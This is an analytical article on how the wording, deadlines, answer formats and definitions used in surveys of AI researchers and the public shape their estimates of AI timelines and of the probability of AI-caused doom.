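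Adamczewski's preferred estimate uses the median and pools the HLMI and FAOL answers with equal weight. It gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. Under AI Impacts' method, the 80% date is 2110 for HLMI and 2843 for FAOL. So the researchers' "50% date" can be 2047, 2073 or 2116, depending on which answers an analyst uses and how the analyst combines them. Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that the median is better than the mean, but thinks a single headline figure should include both questions, because otherwise people pick one. Of seven academic works that cited the 2023 HLMI or FAOL dates, six gave only HLMI. AI Impacts had done the same a year earlier in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, leading with the HLMI date and admitting that it was "biasedly" leaving out the FAOL answers.

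AI Impacts plans to use Adamczewski's code for later waves. If it also switches to the median, it will have to recalculate the older dates in the same way, or the change in method will look like a change of opinion.

### Sooner, but by how much?

Between 2022 and 2023, the 50% date moved 13 years earlier for HLMI and 48 years earlier for FAOL. The wording therefore affected the size of the change but not its direction.

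HLMI went from 38 years away to 24, and FAOL from 142 years away to 93, so both waits shortened by a little over a third. The similarity may be partly luck, because the 2022 FAOL date came from only 202 answers and looks unusually late. Between 2016 and 2022, the FAOL date moved 26 years later while the HLMI date moved one year earlier, so even the direction of change depended on the wording. From 2016 to 2023, the 50% date moved 14 years earlier for HLMI and 22 years earlier for FAOL, but both 10% dates moved slightly later.

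The mix of fixed-year and fixed-probability questions can't explain the shift in the HLMI date. Even the version that gave the later date in 2023 put HLMI 34 years away, compared with 37 years for the two versions combined in 2022. But if AI Impacts had used only fixed years in one wave and only fixed probabilities in the next, HLMI would have seemed to move 17 years closer with no change in belief, more than the 13-year shift that made the news.

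AI Impacts has since announced results from the 2024 wave in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The full title includes "sooner than we thought", so the dates have probably moved earlier again. There was good reason for this, since AI experts' forecasts for the previous 18 months turned out to be too slow, according to Todd (2026) in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The 2023 dates are now best treated as a record of what researchers believed that year.

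### How timing gets into p(doom)

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a common name for AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, and HLMI is one strict version of it. The earlier formula, which adds the risk with HLMI to the risk without it, also works for AGI and any deadline *T*. If weaker AI is very unlikely to cause doom, the part without AGI is close to zero, which leaves:

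P(doom by *T*) ≈ P(AGI by *T*) × P(doom by *T* | AGI by *T*)

Suppose a respondent sees a 30% chance of AGI by 2040 and, if it arrives by then, a 20% chance of doom by 2040. Her answer for 2040 is 0.3 × 0.2 = 6%. A year later, rapid progress has convinced her that AGI by 2040 is 70% likely. She considers AGI exactly as dangerous as before, but her answer more than doubles to 0.7 × 0.2 = 14%.

Another respondent also starts at 0.3 × 0.2 = 6%. He comes to expect AGI sooner, but encouraging safety research leads him to halve his estimate of the risk if it arrives, so he ends up at 0.6 × 0.1 = 6%. A survey that collects only the final number would miss both changes.

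With both parts of the answer, an analyst can work out how much each contributed:

change in answer = (change in timing × average risk given AGI) + (change in risk given AGI × average timing)

"Timing" means the probability of AGI by the deadline, and each average is over the two waves. For the second respondent, the rise in timing added 0.3 × 0.15 = 4.5 percentage points, and the fall in risk subtracted 0.1 × 0.45 = 4.5 points.

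The two parts aren't fully independent. If AGI arrives in 2030 instead of 2039, there is more time for a disaster before 2040 and less time to prepare, so a person who changes only her timing may reasonably raise the second number as well. Both numbers must also refer to the same milestone. The 2023 respondents gave HLMI a chance of just over 50% by 2051 and FAOL a chance of 20%. If the risk of doom after either were 20%, p(doom) by 2051 would be at least 10% using HLMI but only 4% using FAOL.

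Timing matters most when the deadline is close. By AI Impacts' method, respondents in 2023 gave HLMI an 80% chance of arriving by 2110, and so a higher chance of arriving within 100 years. If the risk given HLMI stayed the same, certainty that it would arrive in that time could have raised a 100-year p(doom) by at most a quarter of its value. That limit does not apply to answers about the next ten or fifteen years.

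Beliefs about timing can also change a lot within a year. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) explains why Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. An automated coder is AI so useful that a company would sooner lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, assuming no major deliberate slowdown. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given it a 50% chance before 2029. The two posts forecast different milestones, so their dates shouldn't be compared directly, just as dates for HLMI and FAOL shouldn't be. But either change is big enough to move a p(doom) for 2030 substantially between annual waves.

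### Why a fixed deadline lowers the answer

Someone's p(doom) for a fixed deadline can fall over time even if their views about AGI and its dangers don't change, because part of the period has passed without a catastrophe.

Let *S*(*t*) be the probability, as she judges it in 2026, that no catastrophe will have happened by the start of year *t*. In 2026 itself *S* = 1, so her first answer is 1 − *S*(*T*). By the time she answers again in year *t*, she knows that no catastrophe has happened yet. The probability she originally gave to a catastrophe between *t* and *T* was *S*(*t*) − *S*(*T*). She now has to divide this by *S*(*t*), because she has ruled out every future in which the catastrophe came earlier:

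answer at *t* = [*S*(*t*) − *S*(*T*)] / *S*(*t*) = 1 − *S*(*T*) / *S*(*t*)

Take an answer of 25% for doom before 2100, a figure from the 2026 Summit survey of AI safety researchers. Then *S*(2100) = 0.75. If the risk is the same every year, it is about 0.39% a year, and in 2036, with 64 of the 74 years left, the answer is:

1 − 0.75^(64/74) ≈ 22%

Many people who worry about AI think the danger is concentrated in the next couple of decades. If the whole 25% is spread evenly over 2026 to 2046, that is 1.25 points a year, so *S*(2036) = 0.875 and the answer is:

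1 − 0.75 / 0.875 ≈ 14%

A person who thinks the danger starts only after 2046 should still say 25% in 2036. The table shows all three people's answers, and none of them has changed their mind.

| Asked at the start of | Same risk every year | All risk in 2026–2046 | All risk after 2046 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 2027 | 24.7% | 24.1% | 25% |
| 2031 | 23.5% | 20% | 25% |
| 2036 | 22.0% | 14.3% | 25% |
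| 2046 | 18.9% | 0% | 25% |

A person can consistently expect her answer to fall, because surveys only collect answers in futures where people survive. In 2026, the second person thought there was a 12.5% chance that doom would come before 2036 and an 87.5% chance that she would be alive then to answer 14.3%. If doom counts as 100%, the average of these outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, is 12.5% + 0.875 × 14.3% = 25%, which matches her 2026 answer.

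A fixed deadline can also hide a change of mind. If the second person still says 25% in 2036, her answer looks stable, but she now sees nearly twice as much risk in the remaining years as her old view implied. Correcting for this requires knowing when each person expected the danger. If their views hadn't changed, in 2036 she would say 14%, while the person who worries about the second half of the century would still say 25%.

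As time passes, the answer shrinks much faster if the deadline is near. A constant risk that adds up to 10% by the end of 2030 when judged at the start of 2026 adds up to only 6% when judged at the start of 2028.

### Rolling windows have their own drift

A rolling window seems to solve the problem, because the period is always the same length. For a window of *w* years, the answer is:

1 − *S*(*t* + *w*) / *S*(*t*)

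The answer to a question about the next 20 years stays the same over time if the risk is the same every year. Otherwise it can rise or fall. Suppose someone spreads a 25% risk evenly over 2040 to 2060, around the time she expects AGI, and sees no risk before or after. In 2026, she should say 7.5%, because the next 20 years include six of the dangerous years. She should say about 14% in 2031 and 20% in 2036. A newspaper could report that her fear of AI had nearly tripled in a decade, though the only change was that the 20-year window covered more of the dangerous period. Her answer for "before 2100" would have been 25% each time.

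If someone puts all the risk before 2046, her estimate would fall from 25% to 14% over ten years even with a rolling 74-year window, because she considers the years added at the end safe.

The extinction question with a 100-year limit and AI Impacts' fixed-years questions about HLMI all use rolling windows, which count from the year of the survey. "Within 40 years" meant by 2062 in the 2022 survey and by 2063 in the 2023 survey. Adamczewski points out that analysts need the fitted curves to compare forecasts for the same calendar year across surveys.

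A change in a forecast can look larger when it is reported in years remaining than when it is reported as a date. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* reported that the expected wait for HLMI was about eight years shorter than in 2016, having fallen from 45 years to 37. The expected date had moved by only two years, from 2061 to 2059, because six years had passed between the surveys. AI Impacts later recalculated the 2022 date as 2060 after small changes to its code and data cleaning, which reduced the shift to one year.

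### Do people adjust for the length of the period?

All this arithmetic describes what a consistent person should answer. Whether real respondents do so is another matter.

Respondents adjust reasonably well when they can see several periods at once. The median probability of HLMI was 10% within 10 years, 30% within 20 and 50% within 40. But 196 of the 2,778 participants in the 2023 survey gave probabilities that fell as the period got longer, which is inconsistent because anything that happens within 10 years also happens within 20. Seven of them gave three answers that added up to 100%, as if they had to divide the probability among the dates. AI Impacts removed these answers.

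People seem to be much worse at adjusting their estimates for the length of a period when they see only one period. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner describe an experiment in which some forecasters estimated the chance that the Syrian president Bashar al-Assad would fall from power in the next three months, and others estimated it for the next six. Ordinary forecasters gave 40% for three months and 41% for six, though a constant risk of 40% per three months would mean 64% over six. "Superforecasters", who had the best records, gave 15% and 24%, where a constant risk would mean 28% over six months.

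A panel usually shows people one period per wave, so they are in the same position as the forecasters who answered about Assad. Very few will remember that a year has passed and subtract the 0.3 percentage points that a constant risk requires. Many couldn't express such a small change because they answer in multiples of five. A consistent person who rounds to the nearest five would say 25% every year until 2034 and 20% in 2035, which would look like a sudden change of opinion. If respondents ignore the passing of time, an analyst who corrects for it will find a rise in concern that didn't happen.

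For a panel with waves a year or two apart, a fixed deadline several decades away still seems the better choice. Respondents estimate the chance of the same event in every wave, and the expected drift, up to about a point a year in these examples, is small compared with the changes the organizers are likely to be looking for. A fixed deadline works badly once it is only a few years away. A rolling window suits a panel meant to show how much danger people see in the next few years, for instance to guide emergency planning, or one that will run so long that any fixed deadline would expire. If the window is short, the organizers should expect answers to rise as it begins to include the years when people expect AGI, even if nobody has become more pessimistic.

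## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament: percentages, odds and other answer formats

The response format can change p(doom) answers far more than the wordings and deadlines described so far. In one survey, the median probability of human extinction by 2100 was 5%. When researchers later showed the same people examples of rare events and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X", the median was 1 in 15 million.

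The survey was a side project of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran from June to October 2022. Williams counts 169 participants, made up of 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war and other dangers. They estimated the chances of various disasters and tried to persuade each other, with prizes for good arguments. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group changed the other's views much in four months. The median expert gave human extinction by 2100 a 6% chance, and the median superforecaster 1%.

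### The same people, asked again

To compare these forecasters with ordinary people, FRI surveyed 912 college graduates, mostly from the UK and the US, through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They answered in percentages, and their medians fell between those of the superforecasters and the experts. In an interview, Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, FRI's research director recalled wondering whether the institute could simply have asked random people on the internet.

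FRI then asked people from the same sample again, after showing them ten events with known probabilities. For example, a coin lands tails 1 time in 2, lightning kills about 1 person in 300,000, and about 1 newborn in 10 million becomes president of the United States. Respondents filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance" for each risk.

| Median estimate | As a percentage | As 1 in X, after the examples | First answer divided by second |
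|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction by 2100, any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Extinction by 2100, caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

People who retell this result sometimes compare the 5% with the 1 in 30 million, but the first figure is for extinction from any cause and the second is for extinction from AI. For either risk, the drop is nearly six orders of magnitude. In the second survey, at least half of the respondents thought AI was no more than a third as likely to wipe out humanity by 2100 as a random newborn is to become president.

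The ratio between the two risks hardly changed, though. The median for AI was 40% of the median for all causes in the first survey and 50% in the second. People may have had a fairly steady idea of how AI compares with other dangers but very little idea of how big any of them is, although we can't infer what any individual thinks from a ratio of medians.

FRI asked the same people twice rather than using a split ballot. Some would have changed their answers simply because they were asked again, but surely not by a factor of 600,000.

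### Examples or format

FRI changed two things at once, and either could have lowered the answers.

The examples may have influenced answers through anchoring, in which people's estimates shift towards a number they have just seen. To look into this, FRI surveyed the public again without the least likely examples. Several respondents chose the lowest probability on the new list. They may have meant "as unlikely as anything can be", in which case their number depended on which events FRI had listed. Karger is not sure whether these respondents are poor judges of small probabilities or were just expressing that the risk is very low.

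Examples can also make estimates more accurate. During the interview, Karger asked Luisa Rodriguez for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting, and Rodriguez guessed less than 1 in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, Rodriguez raised the guess to 1 in 70,000, close to the true answer of about 1 in 50,000. But this was one person answering one question, and there are statistics on deaths from stings, unlike human extinction.

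The other change was the format. When people answer in percentages, they usually think of whole numbers from 0 to 100. Someone who believes the risk is 1 in 15 million would have to type 0.0000067%, and will more likely put 0% or 1%. In the 1-in-X format, each zero added to X makes the probability ten times smaller, and there is no lowest answer. High probabilities are awkward to enter in this format, because a person who thinks extinction is 75% likely would have to write "1 in 1.33".

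A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed out that people usually see odds used for very unlikely events, such as winning the lottery, while percentages are more common for things like elections, where both outcomes are realistic. To this commenter, a 0.1% chance of extinction feels low and a 1-in-1,000 chance feels high, although the two are equal.

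Some respondents may get the 1-in-X format backwards. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns that readers may think 1 in 700 is more likely than 1 in 500 because 700 is the bigger number. A survey respondent who makes the same mistake will enter a larger X to express greater worry. In a panel, someone who became more afraid of AI and moved from 1 in 500 to 1 in 700 would be recorded as less afraid.

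The preference for whole percentages can't be the full explanation. In the first survey, the public's median for extinction caused by AI by 2030 was 0.001%, so some respondents were willing to type very small percentages when they thought the risk was very small, but they chose not to for 2100.

Another commenter suggested an experiment that could separate the examples from the format. One group would see the rare events as percentages, such as 0.0003% for death by lightning. Another would answer as 1 in X but see only fairly common events, such as rolling a five (1 in 6) or dying in a car accident (1 in 100). With two more groups to repeat FRI's original conditions, this becomes a split ballot with four versions:

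| | Answer as a percentage | Answer as 1 in X |
|---|---|---|
| No rare examples | A | B |
| Rare examples | C | D |

FRI compared A with D. If the answers in C are about as low as those in D, the examples are responsible. If the answers in B are about that low, the format is responsible. The examples and the format might also strengthen each other's effect. Suppose the median for AI extinction is 2% in A, 0.1% in both B and C, and 1 in 30 million in D. Each change by itself then divides the median by 20. If the effects were independent, both changes together would divide it by 400, but in this example they divide it by 600,000. That would mean most people need both the examples and the format before they give tiny probabilities.

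### Would experts do the same?

If AI researchers respond to question formats as the public does, their median of 5% for extinction or a similar catastrophe could result from the percentage format. An FRI employee, commenting in a personal capacity, thought the effect was probably smaller among the tournament's participants. Most of the experts already had considered views on the risks, and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities.

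The critic who had raised the issue agreed but wrote that even a much smaller effect would matter. If superforecasters' estimates fell by a factor of 1,000 and experts' by a factor of 10,000, the tournament's median superforecaster estimate for extinction caused by AI would go from 0.38% to about 1 in 260,000, and the median expert estimate from 3% to about 1 in 330,000. The experts would then be slightly less worried than the superforecasters.

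Some evidence supports the employee's view of superforecasters. Their median estimate for human extinction from AI by 2030 was 0.0001%, or 1 in a million, and their highest estimate for 2100 was about 100 billion times their lowest nonzero estimate. People who give answers like these don't seem to need odds to express a tiny probability.

AI Impacts doubts that its own respondents mean something tiny when they say 5%. Someone whose real estimate was 0.0001% but who felt obliged to give a whole number would say 0% or 1%, so rounding can't explain an answer of 5%. Many researchers also said 10% or 50%, and AI Impacts argues that if 5% meant less than 1%, it would be strange for all of them to be confused as well. It concedes that many answers of 0% and 1% may stand for tiny fractions of a percent, but this hardly affects the results. If a quarter of respondents said 1% and all of them meant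 practically zero, correcting this would lower the mean by a quarter of a percentage point and leave a median of 5% unchanged.

The argument about rounding is convincing. The one about higher answers is weaker, because people sometimes give surprisingly high numbers to express low concern. Karger recalls a New York Times podcast in which the hosts asked Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, for the probability that AI causes human extinction. Khan said she was an optimist who leaned towards the low side, and answered about 15%. People who answer 5% or 50% might likewise just mean "unlikely" or "maybe".

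AI Impacts also argues that if comparisons with rare events such as lightning strikes reliably lowered p(doom), people who had thought a lot about AI should have come across them and ended up with lower numbers. In fact, respondents who reported thinking "a lot" or "a great deal" about how AI would affect society gave numbers similar to or somewhat higher than everyone else's. But people who find the danger plausible are more likely to spend time on it, so reflection could lower everyone's estimate and still leave those who reflect most the most worried, because they started higher. People can also read about AI for years without encountering such comparisons.

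Only an experiment on researchers could settle this. Karger said in September 2024 that FRI hadn't yet tried the 1-in-X question on experts or superforecasters, and in October 2025 AI Impacts knew of only one survey that had shown the effect. For now, there is little reason to think that AI researchers who say 5% really mean 1 in 15 million, but they could still mean something several times lower than 5%. The consistency of their percentages doesn't rule that out, because every version of the question asked for a percentage.

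### Which answer to believe

The lower answer, a 1-in-15-million chance of extinction between 2022 and 2100, looks far too confident as a forecast, though this doesn't make 5% right. It is equivalent to about one extinction every 1.2 billion years. A typical mammal species lasts about a million years, which implies a chance of about 1 in 13,000 of dying out over the same 78 years, more than a thousand times higher. Humans are more numerous and widespread than most mammals, which lowers their risk, but they also have nuclear weapons, which raise it.

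Forecasters can't easily learn from experience how to estimate very small risks. If people estimate the chances of many one-in-a-billion events, probably none will happen, and nobody will find out whether 1% or one in a million was the closer estimate. FRI has therefore been testing ways of asking about small risks with known frequencies, such as death by lightning. In 2024 Karger described a large experiment, led by Pavel Atanasov, in which some ways of asking were producing more accurate answers than others. It had data from only a few hundred people at that point, and Karger did not know whether the result would hold.

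Many of FRI's respondents may not have had a numerical belief about extinction before someone asked for one. Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, describes an instability that psychologists have known about for decades. People mostly treat very small probabilities as zero, but once someone asks them to think about an unlikely event, they give it too much weight. Asking about doom may therefore raise people's estimates, and asking again a year later may have a different effect on those who remember being asked before.

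As a remedy, FRI proposes asking for comparisons, such as whether extinction is more or less likely than death by lightning. A reader of Morris's post suggested having respondents first choose a range, such as between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and then narrow it down. Both methods let people express tiny probabilities without counting zeros. But the organizers would still have to decide which comparisons or ranges to show first, and FRI's work with the shortened list suggests that this choice would affect the answers.

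### Averages and changes on the two scales

Even if everyone answers consistently in both formats, the analyst can get very different results. Suppose three people answer 1 in 10, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 1,000,000. The analyst can convert the answers to probabilities and average those:

(0.1 + 0.001 + 0.000001) / 3 ≈ 0.034, or about 1 in 30

Or the analyst can average the three values of X:

(10 + 1,000 + 1,000,000) / 3 ≈ 334,000, or 1 in 334,000

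The highest probability determines the first result, and the lowest determines the second. The median is 1 in 1,000 either way, which is a good reason to report it.

The same problem arises when estimates change over time. Someone who goes from 1 in 30 million to 1 in 3 million has raised their estimate tenfold, but the change in percentage points is far too small to notice. Going from 20% to 30% adds ten points but multiplies the estimate by only 1.5. At the start of the tournament, superforecasters gave AI extinction by 2100 a 0.5% chance and AI experts gave it 6%. By the end, the figures were 0.38% and 3%. The gap had more than halved in percentage points, from 5.5 to 2.6, but the experts' figure was still about eight times as high, down from twelve. Karger thinks anyone who cares mainly about the ratio should conclude that the two groups barely converged.

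### Asking researchers to name one worry

Some surveys don't ask for probabilities. For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers and included an open question: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% named existential risks. The team concludes that researchers are more "normal" than the public debate suggests, with priorities much like those of the public. They criticize surveys that ask for probabilities of catastrophe because these hide how uncertain and varied scientists' views are.

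The 3% is compatible with the AI Impacts survey, in which between 41% and 51% of researchers, depending on the question, gave extinction or a similar catastrophe at least a 10% chance. A researcher who gives extinction a 10% chance and considers mass misinformation certain may well name misinformation as the bigger worry, especially if it is already happening. If respondents to the two surveys had similar views, at least 38% of researchers (41 − 3) give catastrophe at least a 10% chance but worry more about something else.

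The two surveys may not have reached similar people. AI Impacts reports a response rate of 4% for the London survey and 15% for its own 2023 survey, and says the London team seems to have excluded about a fifth of completed questionnaires. AI Impacts is defending its survey here, but the difference in response rates is large.

The open question is useful because it shows what respondents think of first when nobody has mentioned extinction to them. Many other surveys bring it up themselves. But the open question can't track p(doom). If chatbots took a lot of jobs next year, some researchers who now name extinction would name unemployment instead, and the 3% could fall to 1% even if they all thought extinction more likely than before.

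A 2023 survey of the public by Rethink Priorities, a research organization, found a similar contrast. When asked to pick the most likely cause of human extinction from a list, 42% of respondents chose nuclear war and only 4% chose AI. But when asked how likely AI was to cause extinction within 50 years, only 46% said "not at all likely", so roughly half saw at least a slight chance of it.

### Counting people who say "likely"

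Most polls of the public use verbal labels, probably because they are easier than numbers. In a Rethink Priorities poll, the lowest answer was "not at all likely", which 66% of people chose for extinction by AI within 10 years and 46% chose for extinction within 50 years. People took some account of the longer period, but the labels don't show how much higher they thought the probability was.

A YouGov poll question from the same year had no deadline, and 44% of respondents considered AI "somewhat" or "very" likely to cause the end of the human race. "Somewhat likely" does not necessarily mean more than 50%, so this result doesn't show that the typical person's p(doom) is close to even. FRI's public survey, which used percentages and a deadline of 2100, had a median of 2%.

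YouGov's other results suggest that many people didn't use "likely" to mean "more than 50%". In the same poll, 70% said nuclear war was somewhat or very likely to end the human race. If everyone rated both dangers, at least 14% of respondents (70 + 44 − 100) must have called both likely. The human race can end only once, so unless these people were imagining AI that starts a nuclear war, they can't have given each danger more than a 50% chance. Some may have taken the question to be about what *could* wipe out humanity. That would also help explain why only 34% thought humanity was likely to go extinct within 100 years, although the time limit must account for some of the difference.

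Even when everyone understands the question, the share of people who choose a label is not a probability. Let *b*ᵢ be person *i*'s probability of doom, and *t*ᵢ the lowest probability that this person would call "somewhat likely". The poll then measures:

share = (number of people with *b*ᵢ ≥ *t*ᵢ) / (number of people asked)

Suppose 40 people out of 100 see a 5% chance of doom and call it "somewhat likely", while the other 60 see no chance. The headline figure is 40%, but the average p(doom) is 2%. In another group of 100, ten people see an 80% chance and the rest see none. The headline figure is only 10%, but the average p(doom) is 8%, four times as high as in the first group.

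The share of people who say they are "worried" or "concerned" is even less like a probability estimate, because worry also depends on how bad the outcome would be. A parent may worry more about a 1% chance of losing a child than about a 60% chance of rain.

The thresholds can also move between waves. A woman who put p(doom) at 5% in 2025 may have called that "somewhat likely" because 5% seemed high for the end of the world. If she then read Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% in September 2026, her own 5% might seem low. She could answer "not very likely" in the next wave without having changed her estimate, and a poll that offered only labels would count her as someone who had stopped worrying.

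## Surveys of AI safety researchers: what counts as doom

People who work on AI safety give much higher probabilities of doom than AI researchers in general. Their median was 30% in one survey and 25% in another, compared with 5% or 10% in AI Impacts' surveys. They have also thought harder than most about what counts as doom, but some mean only extinction while others include futures in which everyone is alive and comfortable.

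### From extinction to a wasted future

The narrowest definition in common use is human extinction. A broader one adds permanent disempowerment. The broadest is a future drastically less valuable than it could have been. It comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who defined an existential risk as one that would wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". This can include futures in which people stay in charge but waste their opportunities, for example by never settling space.

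If the cause and the deadline are the same, a consistent person must give the second outcome at least as high a probability as the first:

P(extinction) ≤ P(extinction or permanent disempowerment)

People who think that extinction and disempowerment always destroy most of the future's value must rate a drastically less valuable future as at least as likely as either. Someone who would happily hand over control to AIs that share human values may not see disempowerment as much of a loss, so they can consistently rate it as more likely than a drastically less valuable future.

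Death tolls need a separate scale. The chance that more than 10% of people die within five years must be at least as high as the chance that more than 60% do, which must be at least as high as the chance that everyone does. But the definitions alone don't settle whether a 10% or 60% death toll is more likely than disempowerment, because AI could take control without killing anyone, and humanity could lose a billion people and recover.

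| What happens | Extinction | Extinction or disempowerment | Drastically less valuable future | Over 10% of people die |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills everyone within a year | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless what replaces people is valuable | Yes |
| AI takes over peacefully and confines people to the solar system | No | Yes | Disputed | No |
| A dictator uses AI to rule the world forever | No | Disputed | Yes | No |
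| People stay in control but never settle space | No | No | Disputed | No |
| An AI-designed virus kills a billion people, and civilization recovers | No | No | No | Yes |

Outcomes that only some people count as doom could make up most of the probability. In an online discussion of p(doom), one person thought it would be a good outcome if humans got the solar system and AI got the rest of the reachable universe. Another replied that this would leave humanity with one star out of billions of galaxies, which is an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition. On this view, an optimist with a p(doom) of 10% to 20% might also put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 90%.

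A small online poll asked people for the mildest scenario they would still call doom, and about 80% of the 21 respondents did not include disempowerment. The median chance of a catastrophe with mass loss of life, given AGI, was 15%, and so was the median chance of disempowerment without such a catastrophe. Someone with both estimates has a p(doom) of 15% or 30%, depending on whether they count disempowerment as doom. No more than 12 people gave either estimate, so these figures only illustrate how the definition can change the answer.

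### Bensinger's two questions

In May 2021 Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) sent a survey to about 117 people who studied long-term risks from AI. They worked at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, the funder Open Philanthropy and two university research centers, or had recently left OpenAI. Forty-four of them (about 38%) answered.

Both questions asked for the chance that the future's overall value will be "drastically less than it could have been". They differed in the cause:

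- In the research question, the cause was humanity not doing enough technical AI safety research. The median answer was 20% and the mean about 30%.
- In the misalignment question, the cause was AI systems not doing what the people deploying them wanted or intended. The median was 30% and the mean about 40%.

Several respondents explained the higher numbers for misalignment by saying that researchers might solve the technical problems but developers might ignore the solution, or that no amount of research would be enough.

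The averages depended heavily on who answered. Five respondents said they worked at MIRI, and their mean answer to the misalignment question was 80%. Without them and the respondents who named no employer, the mean was 28% and the median 26%.

Respondents' comments show how much their answers depended on how they read the question. One answered 50% to the misalignment question, which included futures in which nobody ever builds advanced AI, since AI then never does what people want. On the most plausible narrow reading, this respondent thought that "maybe my answer is more like 15%". Another answered 56% but would have said 38% if taking the words literally, because some people who deploy AI have bad intentions, and the world may be better off if their systems disobey.

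### How much less is "drastically less"?

After Bensinger published the results, a reader asked whether "drastically less" was relative or absolute. A future 99.9% as good as it could have been would be a great success in relative terms, but if the future could include trillions of lives on other planets, the missing 0.1% would be an enormous absolute loss.

Bensinger had meant a large relative loss and replied that no respondent had expressed this confusion. But one had come close, calling the phrase confusing because it could mean either a destroyed world or a wonderful future that could have been far better. That respondent answered 20% to "split the difference".

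People who agreed to define an existential catastrophe as a relative loss still disagreed about how large the loss had to be. Bensinger would count a loss of 10% of the future's potential. Others in the discussion preferred the philosopher Toby Ord's view that very little of humanity's potential remains after such a catastrophe, which suggests a loss of 90% or more.

Suppose a respondent sees a 20% chance of losing at least 90% of the future's value, a 15% chance of losing between 10% and 90%, and a 25% chance of losing between 0.1% and 10%. Her answer is then:

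- 20% if only a loss of at least 90% counts
- 20% + 15% = 35% if a loss of 10% is enough
- 20% + 15% + 25% = 60% if a loss of 0.1% is enough

Bensinger left the threshold vague on purpose, so that respondents wouldn't fixate on it when many AI catastrophes would destroy nearly everything of value. This is reasonable for respondents who expect failure to be almost total, because they would give the same answer for any threshold. It works less well for those who expect a mediocre future, and the survey can't show how many did. Bensinger later agreed that a number would have been better.

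A similar survey from 2020 shows how much results can differ even when people have had little time to change their minds. Its organizers asked 75 researchers, some from the same organizations, for the chance of an existential catastrophe due to AI. They counted misuse and poor use of AI as well as misalignment, so the answers should have been higher than those to Bensinger's misalignment question. They were lower, with a median of 10% and a mean of 23%.

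The typical p(doom) in Bensinger's survey was three times as high as in the 2020 survey about a year earlier, but this doesn't necessarily mean that safety researchers had become more pessimistic. Only one of the 43 respondents who named an employer in the 2020 survey worked at MIRI, compared with five of 27 in Bensinger's. Some 2020 respondents may also have read "existential catastrophe" as extinction, even though the organizers had defined it. Bensinger let people write any number, but the 2020 respondents chose from a list with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have made low answers seem more normal.

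### The 2026 Summit survey

In February 2026, people about to attend the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting of leaders in AI safety and related fields, answered the question "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" Among the 59 who allowed the organizers to share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. The answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and nine people said 70% or more.

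The organizers defined AGI for their question about timelines but left respondents to decide what disempowerment meant. One did not count a future in which human preferences still have a major influence, even if humans as they are today no longer exist. Another counted only futures in which few or none of our values survive. A third found the idea hard to define because most people have limited control over their lives even now. One respondent put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, which they said might not make the future bad.

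The question behind the 25% doesn't mention AI, so strictly speaking the figure isn't a p(doom). One respondent, who thought full extinction would be hard to cause, said most of their probability came from the wider effects of technology, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilization.

### Why the two surveys don't show a trend

The median fell from 30% on Bensinger's misalignment question to 25% on the Summit question, and the mean fell from about 40% to 34%. Almost everything about the two surveys was different, so the drop doesn't show that AI safety experts became slightly more hopeful over five years of rapid progress.

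| | Bensinger, May 2021 | Summit, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Future drastically less valuable than it could have been | Extinction or permanent disempowerment |
| Cause | AI not doing what its deployers wanted | Any |
| Deadline | None | Before 2100 |
| People invited | Researchers at six organizations and former OpenAI staff | Leaders and thinkers chosen for a summit |
| Answers counted | 44 of about 117 invited | 59 whose authors agreed to share them |
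| Length | Two main questions | Longer survey, also covering AGI dates and spending priorities |
| Possible influences | An online debate about AI risk, and Bensinger's job at MIRI | The summit's agenda and attendees' memos |

The surveys are also not a panel. Some people may have answered both, but nobody has matched their answers.

The Summit's 2100 deadline should lower the answers because it excludes anything that happens later, while including every cause should raise them. The narrower outcome should lower answers from people who worry about a wasted future, but it may raise answers from people who count a benevolent takeover as disempowerment and don't think it destroys much value.

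Suppose someone took part in both surveys and didn't change her mind. In 2021 she gives misalignment a 30% chance of ruining the future. Five points of this are for disasters after 2100, and another eight are for futures in which people keep control but AI has led them to want the wrong things. In 2026 she leaves out both and adds eight points for nuclear war, pandemics and other causes:

30% − 5% − 8% + 8% = 25%

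Her two answers match the two medians exactly. With slightly different numbers, she could have become much more worried and still given a lower answer.

Who is invited to take a survey may affect the results as much as how the question is worded. A critic of the Summit survey estimated that the Summit's guests represented perhaps 30% of thinking on existential risk and AI safety, and objected that memos widely read at the event had promoted some of the views the survey then found. The organizers replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos, though they didn't have full data.

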